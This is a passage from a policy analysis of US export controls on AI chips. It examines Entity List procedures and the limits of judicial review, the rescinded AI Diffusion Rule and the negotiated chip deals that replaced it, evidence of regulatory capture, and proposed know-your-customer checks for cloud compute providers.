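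If the vote to remove a firm is not unanimous, a department that favours removal can escalate the case to higher committees, which decide by majority. One department's objection therefore does not necessarily block removal. The listed firm can request removal by writing to the committee's chair, and the departments then vote. It cannot escalate the case itself, and the regulations rule out an appeal under Part 756.

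The committee is supposed to vote within 30 days, but that period starts only when the chair circulates the request, and BIS conducts its own review first. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, found that the computer maker Hefei Bitland was added to the list in July 2020 and removed four years later. Three other firms waited three years. In 2025 BIS added 143 names and removed one, by Miller & Chevalier's count, and it made no changes in the first half of 2026. These figures suggest that the committee's regular reviews of the list rarely lead to removals, though they don't show how many listed firms deserved removal or asked for it.

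Some restrictions never reach the public list. The committee may decide to tell a party individually, through what officials call an "is informed" letter.

### What Congress took from the courts

Someone who loses before an American agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies make rules and decisions. A judge then reviews the agency's file and sets the decision aside if it is arbitrary or the evidence doesn't support it.

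The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the functions that officials exercise under it from the APA's main provisions on hearings, rule-making and judicial review, with two exceptions that both concern penalties. A company that BIS accuses of breaking the export rules is entitled to a formal hearing before BIS can fine it, but a company applying for a licence is not entitled to one. This imbalance is older than the 2018 Act. The National Academies, writing about the previous export statute, observed that companies could get a court to review an enforcement action far more easily than an administrative decision.

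The exemption also lets BIS change a rule without first consulting the public. In November 2026, BIS relied on it to prolong a suspension without prior notice or comment (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). BIS can still invite comments, as it did on its new chip rule, but that rule took effect on the day of publication.

A court can still examine whether BIS has acted entirely outside its legal powers (*ultra vires*) or violated the Constitution.

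Changji Esquel Textile, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, tried the first of these. The US government has determined that China imprisons Uyghurs in the region and subjects them to forced labour. BIS put the company on the Entity List in July 2020 for using such labour. The company denied this, petitioned BIS, and sued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) that the claim was unlikely to succeed.

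To win on this ground, a claimant must show that Congress barred review only by implication and that no other route to review exists. The claimant must also show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake of law or fact is not enough. The judges compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

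Esquel mainly argued that the 2018 Act did not let the Commerce Secretary list a firm for human rights abuses. The Act tells the Secretary to list foreigners who threaten national security under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on infrastructure, but it mentions human rights in a different subsection. The judges pointed to a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act unless a law prohibits it, and they found no such prohibition.

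Esquel also complained that BIS had not produced the specific facts that its own regulation requires. The judges doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it only breaks its own regulation. In any case, they said, this kind of review did not call for them to examine BIS's factual findings or explanation. They therefore did not consider whether the mill used forced labour, the only disputed fact that mattered to the company. BIS may show a court classified evidence in private, much as authorities could in the Kadi case, but this is of little use when the judge cannot weigh the facts.

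Moloney expects courts to uphold most listings, but she thinks listed firms may fare somewhat better since 2024, when the Supreme Court in *Loper Bright* told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. She may still be overestimating the firms' chances, because *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, from which BIS is exempt, and the *Esquel* judges had already said that *ultra vires* claims are harder to win than claims under the old deferential test.

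### Why Xiaomi succeeded

In January 2021 the Defense Department declared the smartphone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", which prohibited Americans from trading in its securities. Xiaomi's lawsuit went so differently because, as Pagano explains in *Contrary to National Security*, the Administrative Procedure Act did apply to the Pentagon's list, so Judge Rudolph Contreras could read the memo behind the decision. In March he found that the evidence was plainly too weak, and Xiaomi came off the list.

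The same thing happened more recently to WuXi AppTec, a company on a newer Pentagon list. On August 7, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing the company's listing (Ropes & Gray, 2026). He found factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons for it.

Esquel and Xiaomi both complained that the government lacked the facts to support listing them, but only Xiaomi got a court to rule on that complaint, because the Pentagon had listed Xiaomi and the Commerce Department had listed Esquel. We can't know whether Esquel would have won if a judge had reviewed its file. Pentagon listings have since survived ordinary judicial review, so the government can still win when a judge examines its evidence.

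### Hesai and DJI

The newer Pentagon list names "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A listed company cannot win contracts from the Defense or Homeland Security departments and is ineligible for some Energy Department grants and loans. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided two cases about the list within four days, and Judge Bradley Garcia wrote both opinions.

Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars measure distances. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately replaced it with another that included new grounds and evidence, which Hesai had not seen. Hesai claimed that this denied it due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution requires before the government takes someone's liberty or property.

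Under what American courts call the stigma-plus test, such a claim requires damage to the claimant's reputation and either the loss of a legal right or benefit or a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the claimant out of its trade. The leading case, from 1971, concerned a police chief who posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman. The notices shamed her publicly and took away a right that everybody else had.

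In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, decided on August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that Hesai was in a similar position. The Pentagon had publicly called Hesai a Chinese military company, and federal law automatically disqualified it from contracts. Hesai did not have to name a contract it hoped to win.

The Pentagon therefore had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing, before making the listing final. The Pentagon argued that the list protects national security. The judges said this could affect what Hesai was entitled to see, since some evidence is classified, but could not by itself justify waiting to hear from Hesai until after the listing was final. To justify that delay, the government must show a specific need for urgency or surprise. The Pentagon suggested that companies warned in advance might spin off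 assets or hide their owners, but it had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do so.

The Pentagon also argued that the omission was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence that might have changed the result. The judges refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference. Although Hesai won a right to be heard, the judges sent the case back without cancelling the listing, and the Pentagon had meanwhile put the company on its June 2026 list as well.

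The drone maker DJI had lost the same constitutional argument on August 14. It too had received no warning before its listing, but it argued only that the stigma had shut it out of its trade. DJI had lost large customers, and several states had stopped their agencies from using its drones, but by one estimate it still had 90% of the world's consumer market. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that these losses fell well short of the standard. DJI had mentioned the ban on Pentagon contracts but based no argument on it, so the judges would not consider the theory on which Hesai won. The different results probably reflect how the lawyers framed their claims more than how the Pentagon treated the companies.

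DJI did win on another point. The Pentagon's report had a section on how the company contributes to China's defence industry, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. The trial judge had still upheld the finding that DJI contributes, relying on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. The appeals judges said that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. They told the trial judge to reconsider the finding, and said the judge could read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers could see some of it.

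The DJI case also shows the limits of ordinary review. The Pentagon had found that DJI was receiving Chinese state assistance. The Pentagon's public evidence was a news article about the benefits that come with an official status DJI holds. DJI objected that the article didn't prove it was currently receiving those benefits, but the judges upheld the finding because they thought the inference was reasonable.

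### Whether Hesai helps a refused chip buyer

Hesai's victory depended on a public label and the loss of a legal right, and the refusal to license the 800 chips may involve neither. BIS writes privately to the server maker without accusing anyone in public, and both companies and universities can try again with another order. The refusal also doesn't take away a right to export the chips, because the law already required a licence. An applicant might claim that the licence was its property, but American courts accept this only where the law entitles the applicant to the benefit, and BIS has too much discretion for that. The server maker would probably lose before a judge considered what procedure it was owed.

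An applicant refused a licence would also have less to gain than Hesai did. BIS already has to tell applicants that it intends to refuse a licence and wait for their reply. The Hesai ruling would add a right to see the unclassified evidence, which the licensing rules don't provide. A company that loses an existing licence has a better case, because BIS is taking away something it already holds and may do so without warning.

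The reasoning fits the Entity List much better. A listing closely resembles the notice in the liquor shops, since in both cases officials publish a name and forbid sellers to supply the named party. The 2018 Act rules out review under the APA but does not mention constitutional claims. Esquel's complaint included a due process claim, but its request for an injunction relied only on the *ultra vires* argument, so the appeals court did not decide the constitutional claim.

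A foreign firm would face two obstacles. The first is that many foreign companies cannot invoke the Constitution at all. *Challenging National Security List Designations in U.S. Courts* (Shi, 2026) identifies this problem across several American lists. The Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate in the United States, and Hesai sued together with a subsidiary. The Entity List can also include companies with no US operations. A Chinese laboratory with an office in California might therefore get a hearing that the Malaysian university could not.

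The other obstacle is that BIS may have a good reason not to warn a firm before listing it. A firm that knew it was about to lose access to American chips could buy several years' supply before the listing took effect. The Hesai judges mentioned an earlier case in which the government could seize a yacht without warning because the owner might have sailed it away. Stockpiling chips looks closer to that than to anything the Pentagon alleged about Hesai.

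This argument justifies delaying the firm's reply until after the listing, but not ignoring the reply. It hardly applies when a firm that has been on the list for years asks to be removed. In one of the precedents behind the Hesai ruling, an Iranian group had asked to be removed from the State Department's list of terrorist organisations. The court held that the group should have been able to answer the unclassified evidence before the Secretary of State refused. Hesai may therefore be most useful against BIS in petitions for removal, where the unanimity rule and the long waits do most harm.

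### Getting the file through a records request

Some listed firms have tried to obtain the evidence under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. BIS listed the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC in December 2022. In September 2023 YMTC's law firm, Husch Blackwell, asked for the proposal and attachments on which the committee had voted.

BIS found 553 pages of Entity List documents and at first withheld them all. It later released 17 pages in full or in further instalments and 124 in part, so about three-quarters stayed entirely secret. In October 2025 Judge John Bates found BIS's justifications inadequate, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). BIS had said that releasing top-secret material would gravely damage national security but had not explained how. It had also read the confidentiality clause of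 the 2018 Act too broadly, even though Congress had called in that Act for a transparent export control system.

This was only a partial victory. Bates denied both sides' requests for immediate judgment and declined for the time being to read the documents himself, so the ruling did not give YMTC's lawyers the remaining pages, two years after their request. Even with a complete file, YMTC would only have learned what it needed to answer, because the records law does not oblige the committee to reconsider anything.

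### A statute that kept expiring

American export controls used to rest on a temporary law, the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress let it lapse in 1990 and again in 1994, and later revived it both times. It lapsed for the last time on August 20, 2001.

Three days before the deadline, President George W. Bush signed an order that kept the export controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control trade after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. BIS licensed exports on that basis for almost seventeen years. The expiry date failed at its main purpose because officials kept the power without winning a vote.

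Congress replaced the old law in August 2018. Moloney describes the new Act as a permanent basis for export controls, and the Act sets no expiry date for the licensing power. The President must tell two congressional committees about proposed changes to the regulations and explain them, but Congress doesn't have to approve the changes or vote to renew the power.

This loss was smaller than it seems, because a law that states its purposes is probably a better basis for permanent controls than a seventeen-year emergency.

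The clearest deadline in the current system applies to a suspension of controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half-owned by firms already on a restricted list. In November, during trade talks with China, it suspended that rule for a year, and it has since prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. The rule will then take effect again unless BIS acts first.

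### How the regime scores

| Test | Licence denial: text | Licence denial: practice | Entity List: text | Entity List: practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Contestability | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Partial |
| Reviewability | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Sunset | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Resistance to capture | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Unknown |
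| Pluralism of gatekeepers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The US export licensing system gets the top rating for privacy because BIS examines firms, shipments and end uses, not ordinary people's computing. The November 2026 rule comes closer to intruding on privacy because it makes data centres and chip sellers check who owns their customers, but it targets companies that use significant amounts of compute.

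A licence applicant is better placed than a listed firm to contest a decision, because it can reply before the decision becomes final. Licence files are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often a reply changes the decision. Listed firms sometimes win removal, but it takes years.

The partial mark for reviewability is low because an independent court can overturn a decision only for an extreme legal error or a constitutional violation. In practice, this has not been enough to help challengers such as FedEx, which disputed BIS's power to penalise it for shipments it did not know were illegal and lost under the same *ultra vires* standard as Esquel.

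Several departments take part in both procedures. Pagano notes that the committee behind the Entity List has sometimes split over whether to add a firm, so its members don't simply copy one another. But they all answer to the same president and can draw on the same intelligence. BIS can also, without consulting the other departments, announce that it intends to deny a licence.

Resistance to capture is the hardest criterion to judge, because the legal grounds for a listing are broad and the licensing and appeal rules don't require officials to disclose their contacts with interested firms. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November chip rule and directed its release, although the 2018 Act gives that job to the Commerce Secretary, in consultation with State, Defense and Energy. The suspension of the ownership rule during trade talks also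 suggests that officials were using a security control to bargain. Neither episode would meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because foreign policy is one of the Act's stated purposes and nothing shows that a company sought the change and got it. If a company had, the evidence would probably be in files that BIS is entitled to keep confidential.

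## From published chip quotas to negotiated deals

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip quotas. Before companies had to comply, the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, and it began to settle the largest sales by negotiating with foreign governments and chipmakers. Both approaches rest on the 2018 Act and its licensing system, so comparing them is a fair way to examine whether published rules resist capture better than discretion does.

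### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS set its quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 with 16-bit numbers.

The law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, describes three tiers of countries. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, whose companies could mostly buy chips without a licence. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS refused licences by default. Tier 2 was every other country, including India, Switzerland, Malaysia and the NATO members Poland and Portugal. A buyer in Tier 2 had four routes to chips.

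| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | Any buyer with no Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s |
| Ordinary licence | Any buyer with no Tier 3 parent | The country's quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s |
| National authorised operator | Data-centre companies from outside Tier 3 | A separate allocation for each company in each country |
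| Renting from a universal authorised operator | Customers of approved Tier 1 companies | No fixed number of chips, but limits on where the operator could put them |

BIS presumed it should approve licences until a country's quota ran out, after which it would refuse them. A government could double its country's quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

A universal operator could place no more than 25% of its computing power in Tier 2 countries and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

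The Malaysian university's 800 chips, if they were H100s, would have come to about 12.7 million TPP, less than half the small-order limit, so the university would have needed no licence. It would have signed a certificate that it was within its yearly limit, and the server maker would have sent BIS a copy. But a limit fixed in TPP allows fewer chips as the chips get faster. At 36,000 TPP each, 800 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would have come to 28.8 million and exceeded the limit.

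Neither a country nor a firm could do much to change its tier. BIS had written the list of Tier 1 countries into the regulations, so a government that wanted to move up had to persuade Washington to amend them. A firm's treatment depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered, so a Tier 2 company could not get Tier 1 treatment by opening a subsidiary in Germany. Anyone could send BIS comments until May 15, 2025. A firm refused because its country's quota had run out would have known why, but it would have had no claim about itself to rebut.

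### Rescission by press release

Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it had told staff not to enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a risk-data company, Nvidia had spoken out against the rule, and BIS's reasons for dropping it matched the industry's criticisms. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

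A press release could not repeal the rule, which remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, who said in June 2025 that she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published, even though the government had promised not to enforce them.

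A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule. Commerce should therefore have submitted it to both houses of Congress, which would have had 60 days to reject it under a special procedure. Commerce had argued that it was only announcing the start of a process. GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal but not for the order to stop enforcement, though its opinion could not restore the quotas.

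Non-enforcement may also have weakened BIS's requirement that chip factories check whom they are making advanced chips for. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, argued that these checks worked only alongside the licence requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing. She wrote that factories could once again make chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. This was an opponent's reading of the rules, and she identified a loophole but no shipment that had gone through it.

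### Deals with governments and chipmakers

In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The basic quota under the Diffusion Rule would have been about 50,000 H100s over three years, though authorised operators could have brought in more. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. That November, Commerce approved sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, subject to security and reporting conditions.

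The negotiations over China were mostly with chipmakers. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. The administration restricted the H20 in spring 2025 and let sales resume in July, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*. In August, news organisations reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in exchange for licences. President Trump confirmed the deal and said he had asked for 20% before Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, bargained him down. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

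The arrangement was legally doubtful because the 2018 Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time in return for a 25% share. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January without prior public comment, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

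To qualify for this review, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The application must also list any remote users who are based in China or six other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. BIS and the other departments can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

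Requiring tests in an American laboratory also makes the chips subject to a US tariff. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the January rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States, so they have to enter the country before going to a Chinese buyer. The day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of the same chips, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains. BIS's stated reason for the test is to confirm the chips' performance. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describe the detour as a way to collect the tariff.

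Collecting the money as an import tariff probably avoids the bans on licence fees and export taxes. It also required Trump to find that imports of these chips threaten national security, which is odd because the chips enter the country only on their way to China.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy could let Chinese buyers purchase just under one million H200s. That is about twenty times the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule gave Poland or Switzerland.

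### Where the rules stand in December 2026

BIS also tried to write a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and the White House review office announced on March 13 that BIS had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Press reports that month described a draft that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. Because BIS had submitted it as a final rule, chip buyers would have had no formal chance to comment before it took effect.

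The repeal came in the rule of November 19, 2026, which also introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the controls on the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced AI models. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing.

BIS also added a worldwide control on data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

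None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects the January policy, so case-by-case review of H200 sales to China appears to continue. The Malaysian university needs a licence for 800 H100s that it could have bought without one under the quota system, and it has no published quota from which to judge its chances of approval.

### Predictable limits or room to bargain

In the text of the Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS noted that the 2018 Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also flexible enough to adapt. Supporters of quotas can cite the quoted requirements, while those who prefer deals can cite the need for flexibility.

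Published quotas let everyone in a tier read the same numbers. A company planning a data centre in Poland would have known the country's limit, what an authorised operator had to do, and that a competitor had no better terms. Officials would also have had less room to favour a particular buyer.

The quotas were less fair than they looked, since India and Iceland had the same basic quota although India has several thousand times as many people. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also found no stated method for dividing a quota when several companies applied at once for more than remained. Companies would probably have applied before their purchases were definite, to hold a place. BIS relied on buyers to report their own small orders, so a firm at its limit might have bought more through another company. Authorised operators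 could avoid the country quota, but CSIS thought a Tier 2 company might have to disclose trade secrets to become one.

The quotas could also have favoured large American cloud companies, which could become universal operators and build across Tier 2, while local rivals faced a limit in each country. This looks like the barrier to competition that Stigler expected regulated industries to want. But Microsoft, which was likely to benefit, publicly asked the government to drop the quantity limits, which is some evidence that the industry didn't design them.

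Deals let the government treat countries differently for good reasons. The UAE offered investment in America and accepted security conditions, but a quota would have given it no more chips than a neighbour that offered only the standard assurances. The government can also change a deal quickly, and the tariff brings in money.

How much leverage the United States gains over China is less clear. One argument for selling the H200 is that Chinese developers will continue to depend on American chips, but Tang and Tran find that the policy has not slowed Beijing's drive to replace those chips. They cite reports that Chinese regulators approve imports selectively and sometimes require companies to buy Chinese chips as well, in a 70:30 ratio. China can then use American chips to fill a temporary shortage while its own industry grows. The licence conditions are also hard to enforce once the chips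 are in China, where shell companies can hide the real user. Tang and Tran wrote only weeks after the rule, too early to judge its long-term effect, but they show that Beijing also influences how many chips arrive.

A government that receives 25% of each approved sale has a financial reason to approve it. A fixed import tariff is better in this respect than a privately agreed percentage, because the rate is public and nobody has to bargain for it.

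### How far the evidence of capture goes

The strongest evidence concerns lobbying in Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. According to Lawfare, it passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that the White House and its AI adviser, David Sacks, had sided with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on chip exports. The head of the AI developer Anthropic lobbied for tighter limits, which the company presents as a matter of national security. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and needs chips itself, so both sides had commercial interests.

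The H200 case fairly easily meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since BIS moved from presumed denial towards what Nvidia wanted, and Nvidia had openly campaigned for access to China. The public-interest part of the test is harder to meet, because officials who think that sales keep China dependent on American technology can say that the sales serve the public interest as well as Nvidia's. To prove capture, an accuser would need evidence that officials did not believe this, or that their own staff had advised against the sales and Nvidia got the advice overruled. The public evidence supports a finding of strong influence, and perhaps of weak capture.

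The most serious allegation concerns the UAE. *Anatomy of Two Giant Deals* (New York Times, 2025) reported that an Emirati state-backed fund had agreed to use $2 billion of a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company that the Trump and Witkoff families founded. Steve Witkoff was Trump's Middle East envoy. Two weeks later, the White House agreed to give the UAE access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The payments and timing are documented, but the newspaper found no evidence that either deal was explicitly a condition of the other, and the White House denied any connection. A published quota would have made the suspicion easier to test, because anyone could have compared the UAE's allocation with those of other Tier 2 countries.

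The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for five more countries, which Nvidia had little reason to want. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which called the rule a sign that the "Jensen Huang saga" was influencing policy. Huang resigned that month after reports about his personal conduct and soon returned as chief executive. If the Journal is right, chip policy had depended partly on one executive's standing with the administration, which would be a form of arbitrary power even if the new rule is sensible. But the link is the newspaper's interpretation, and BIS had discussed controls on remote access for some time.

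EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are also seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore. The case involves Nvidia, and the lawmakers have not yet concluded that officials mishandled it.

### Listings as bargaining chips

Critics also argue, with good evidence, that the United States now trades its restrictions on Chinese companies for concessions from Beijing. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that the decision to allow H20 sales was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. In November the White House announced that it would suspend the September 2025 ownership rule on affiliates of listed firms, while China suspended new controls on its rare-earth exports.

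Bargaining of this kind may serve the country well, since the magnets matter to American defence companies, but it makes restrictions harder for a listed firm to contest. Under the September 2025 rule, an affected affiliate could ask BIS to modify its restrictions (Federal Register, 2025). That right is useful to a firm restricted because of its ownership or conduct, but it helps little if officials are keeping the restriction to trade away in the next round of talks, since they can still use it as a concession after the firm proves its innocence. A guilty firm may also get relief it has not earned as part of a deal.

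Seven Democratic senators tried to reverse the suspension in March 2026 with a resolution of disapproval, the U.S. Senate's *S. J. RES. 112* (2026). It used the same special procedure GAO later said should have been available for the Diffusion Rule. Restoring the ownership rule would have restricted more companies.

### Bills to let Congress review sales

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a larger role in chip exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 despite opposition from Sacks. As Lawfare explains, the bill sets up two tiers of congressional oversight, and the first covers chips such as the H200 and MI325X. Congress would learn of proposed sales in advance and could try to block them. Axios reports that the bill would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years. (The Chip Security Act, a separate bill, would check where chips go after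 a sale.)

Review by Congress would make capture harder, because officials would have to defend a favourable licence to legislators who are not beholden to the chipmaker. But an applicant that BIS refuses, such as the Malaysian university, could not ask Congress to look at its case, because Congress would review only the sales that officials wanted to approve.

The bill would in effect add a second gatekeeper with a veto. Suppose BIS and Congress each judge wrongly 10% of the time, independently of each other. Then 1% of dangerous sales would go through instead of 10%, but 19% of safe sales would be refused instead of 10%. That trade-off may be reasonable for sales to China, where a mistaken approval could help a rival army. The veto would probably be weaker than these figures suggest, because Congress already reviews large arms sales and has never blocked one with a resolution of disapproval.

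### How the two versions score

The quotas have no mark for practice because BIS never enforced them. The marks for deals cover the Gulf agreements, the revenue shares and the H200 policy together.

| Test | Quotas: text | Deals: text | Deals: practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Strong | Partial | Unknown |
| Contestability | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reviewability | Partial | Partial | Absent |
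| Sunset | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Resistance to capture | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Pluralism of gatekeepers | Partial | Partial | Absent |

Negotiated deals lose a point on privacy because an H200 exporter must list its customer's remote users, who could include individuals. On contestability, Nvidia's case shows that a party can respond to the government and persuade it to change a decision, since the H20 restriction lasted only a few months. A small buyer, however, has only the ordinary licensing procedure.

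The deals get a partial mark for resistance to capture because the January rule publishes its conditions, though the 15% share had no published conditions. On pluralism, several departments review each licence, but Trump has said he settled the price of the H20 licences with one executive.

A court can still strike down an export decision that violates a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, a standard Esquel failed to meet, and the ban on licence fees looks like such a prohibition. But somebody has to sue, and the companies best placed to challenge the 15% share, Nvidia and AMD, had agreed to pay it to get their licences.

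## Identity checks by cloud providers

Instead of buying 800 chips, the Malaysian university could rent them by the hour from an American cloud company, without the chips leaving Virginia. Several proposals would therefore require cloud companies to identify their customers, report some of them to the government and refuse others, under a know-your-customer (KYC) duty like the one banks have. The gatekeeper would then often be a private company, which owes a refused customer much less than BIS does.

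### How the checks would work

Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed design for identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They argue that a government can't recall a chip after export, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time and already knows from its billing records how much compute the customer has used.

The checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim would initially set at the compute needed to train models such as GPT-4. The provider would set alerts at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end the access of any customer that reached it before the checks were complete. The university would be far below the threshold. Running 800 H100s continuously, it would need about two years and eight months to use as much compute as GPT-4's training run.

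A customer above the threshold would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors, the home addresses and birth dates of its owners, and a general description of how it would use the compute. The provider would check these details against government registries and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile might include being on the Entity List, having unclear funding, or ordering far more compute than today's leading models need. It might also include having a senior manager affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, a criterion that quite a few universities would meet.

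*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extends this into four roles for the provider. As securer, it protects the customer's models and data from theft. As record keeper, it records how much compute each customer used. As verifier, it checks customers' claims about their work. For example, if a developer says it is training several small models, the provider checks whether chip-hours, power use and network traffic fit that description or look more like one large training run. As enforcer, it can slow or stop a customer's work, or close the account.

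Closing an account is the easiest of these measures, because providers already do it routinely. In 2024, providers could not block a single model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that suspects one project may therefore cut off all of the customer's projects.

Neither paper explains how a customer could challenge a decision against it. Heim and Fist mention in passing that a licensing scheme should have "a process for appeal and corrective action", but they don't specify who would hear the appeal. Egan and Heim's requirements for providers don't include telling a customer that it matched the high-risk profile.

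Heim and colleagues pay more attention to the opposite danger, that a provider will be too lenient. Google runs data centres for its own AI models, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Provider and developer then both gain from hiding a violation, so the paper recommends outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly antitrust action. The same ties give a provider a commercial reason to refuse or delay service to a customer that competes with its own AI business.

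### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that set no minimum amount of compute for identity checks. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including someone in Kenya trying out a small server for free. Americans would have been exempt once the company had established that they were American.

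The company would have recorded each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, as well as the IP address, date and time of each access to the account. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

Under a separate duty, a provider would have had 15 days to tell the government once it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model from theft. BIS left the technical definition of such a model to later rules.

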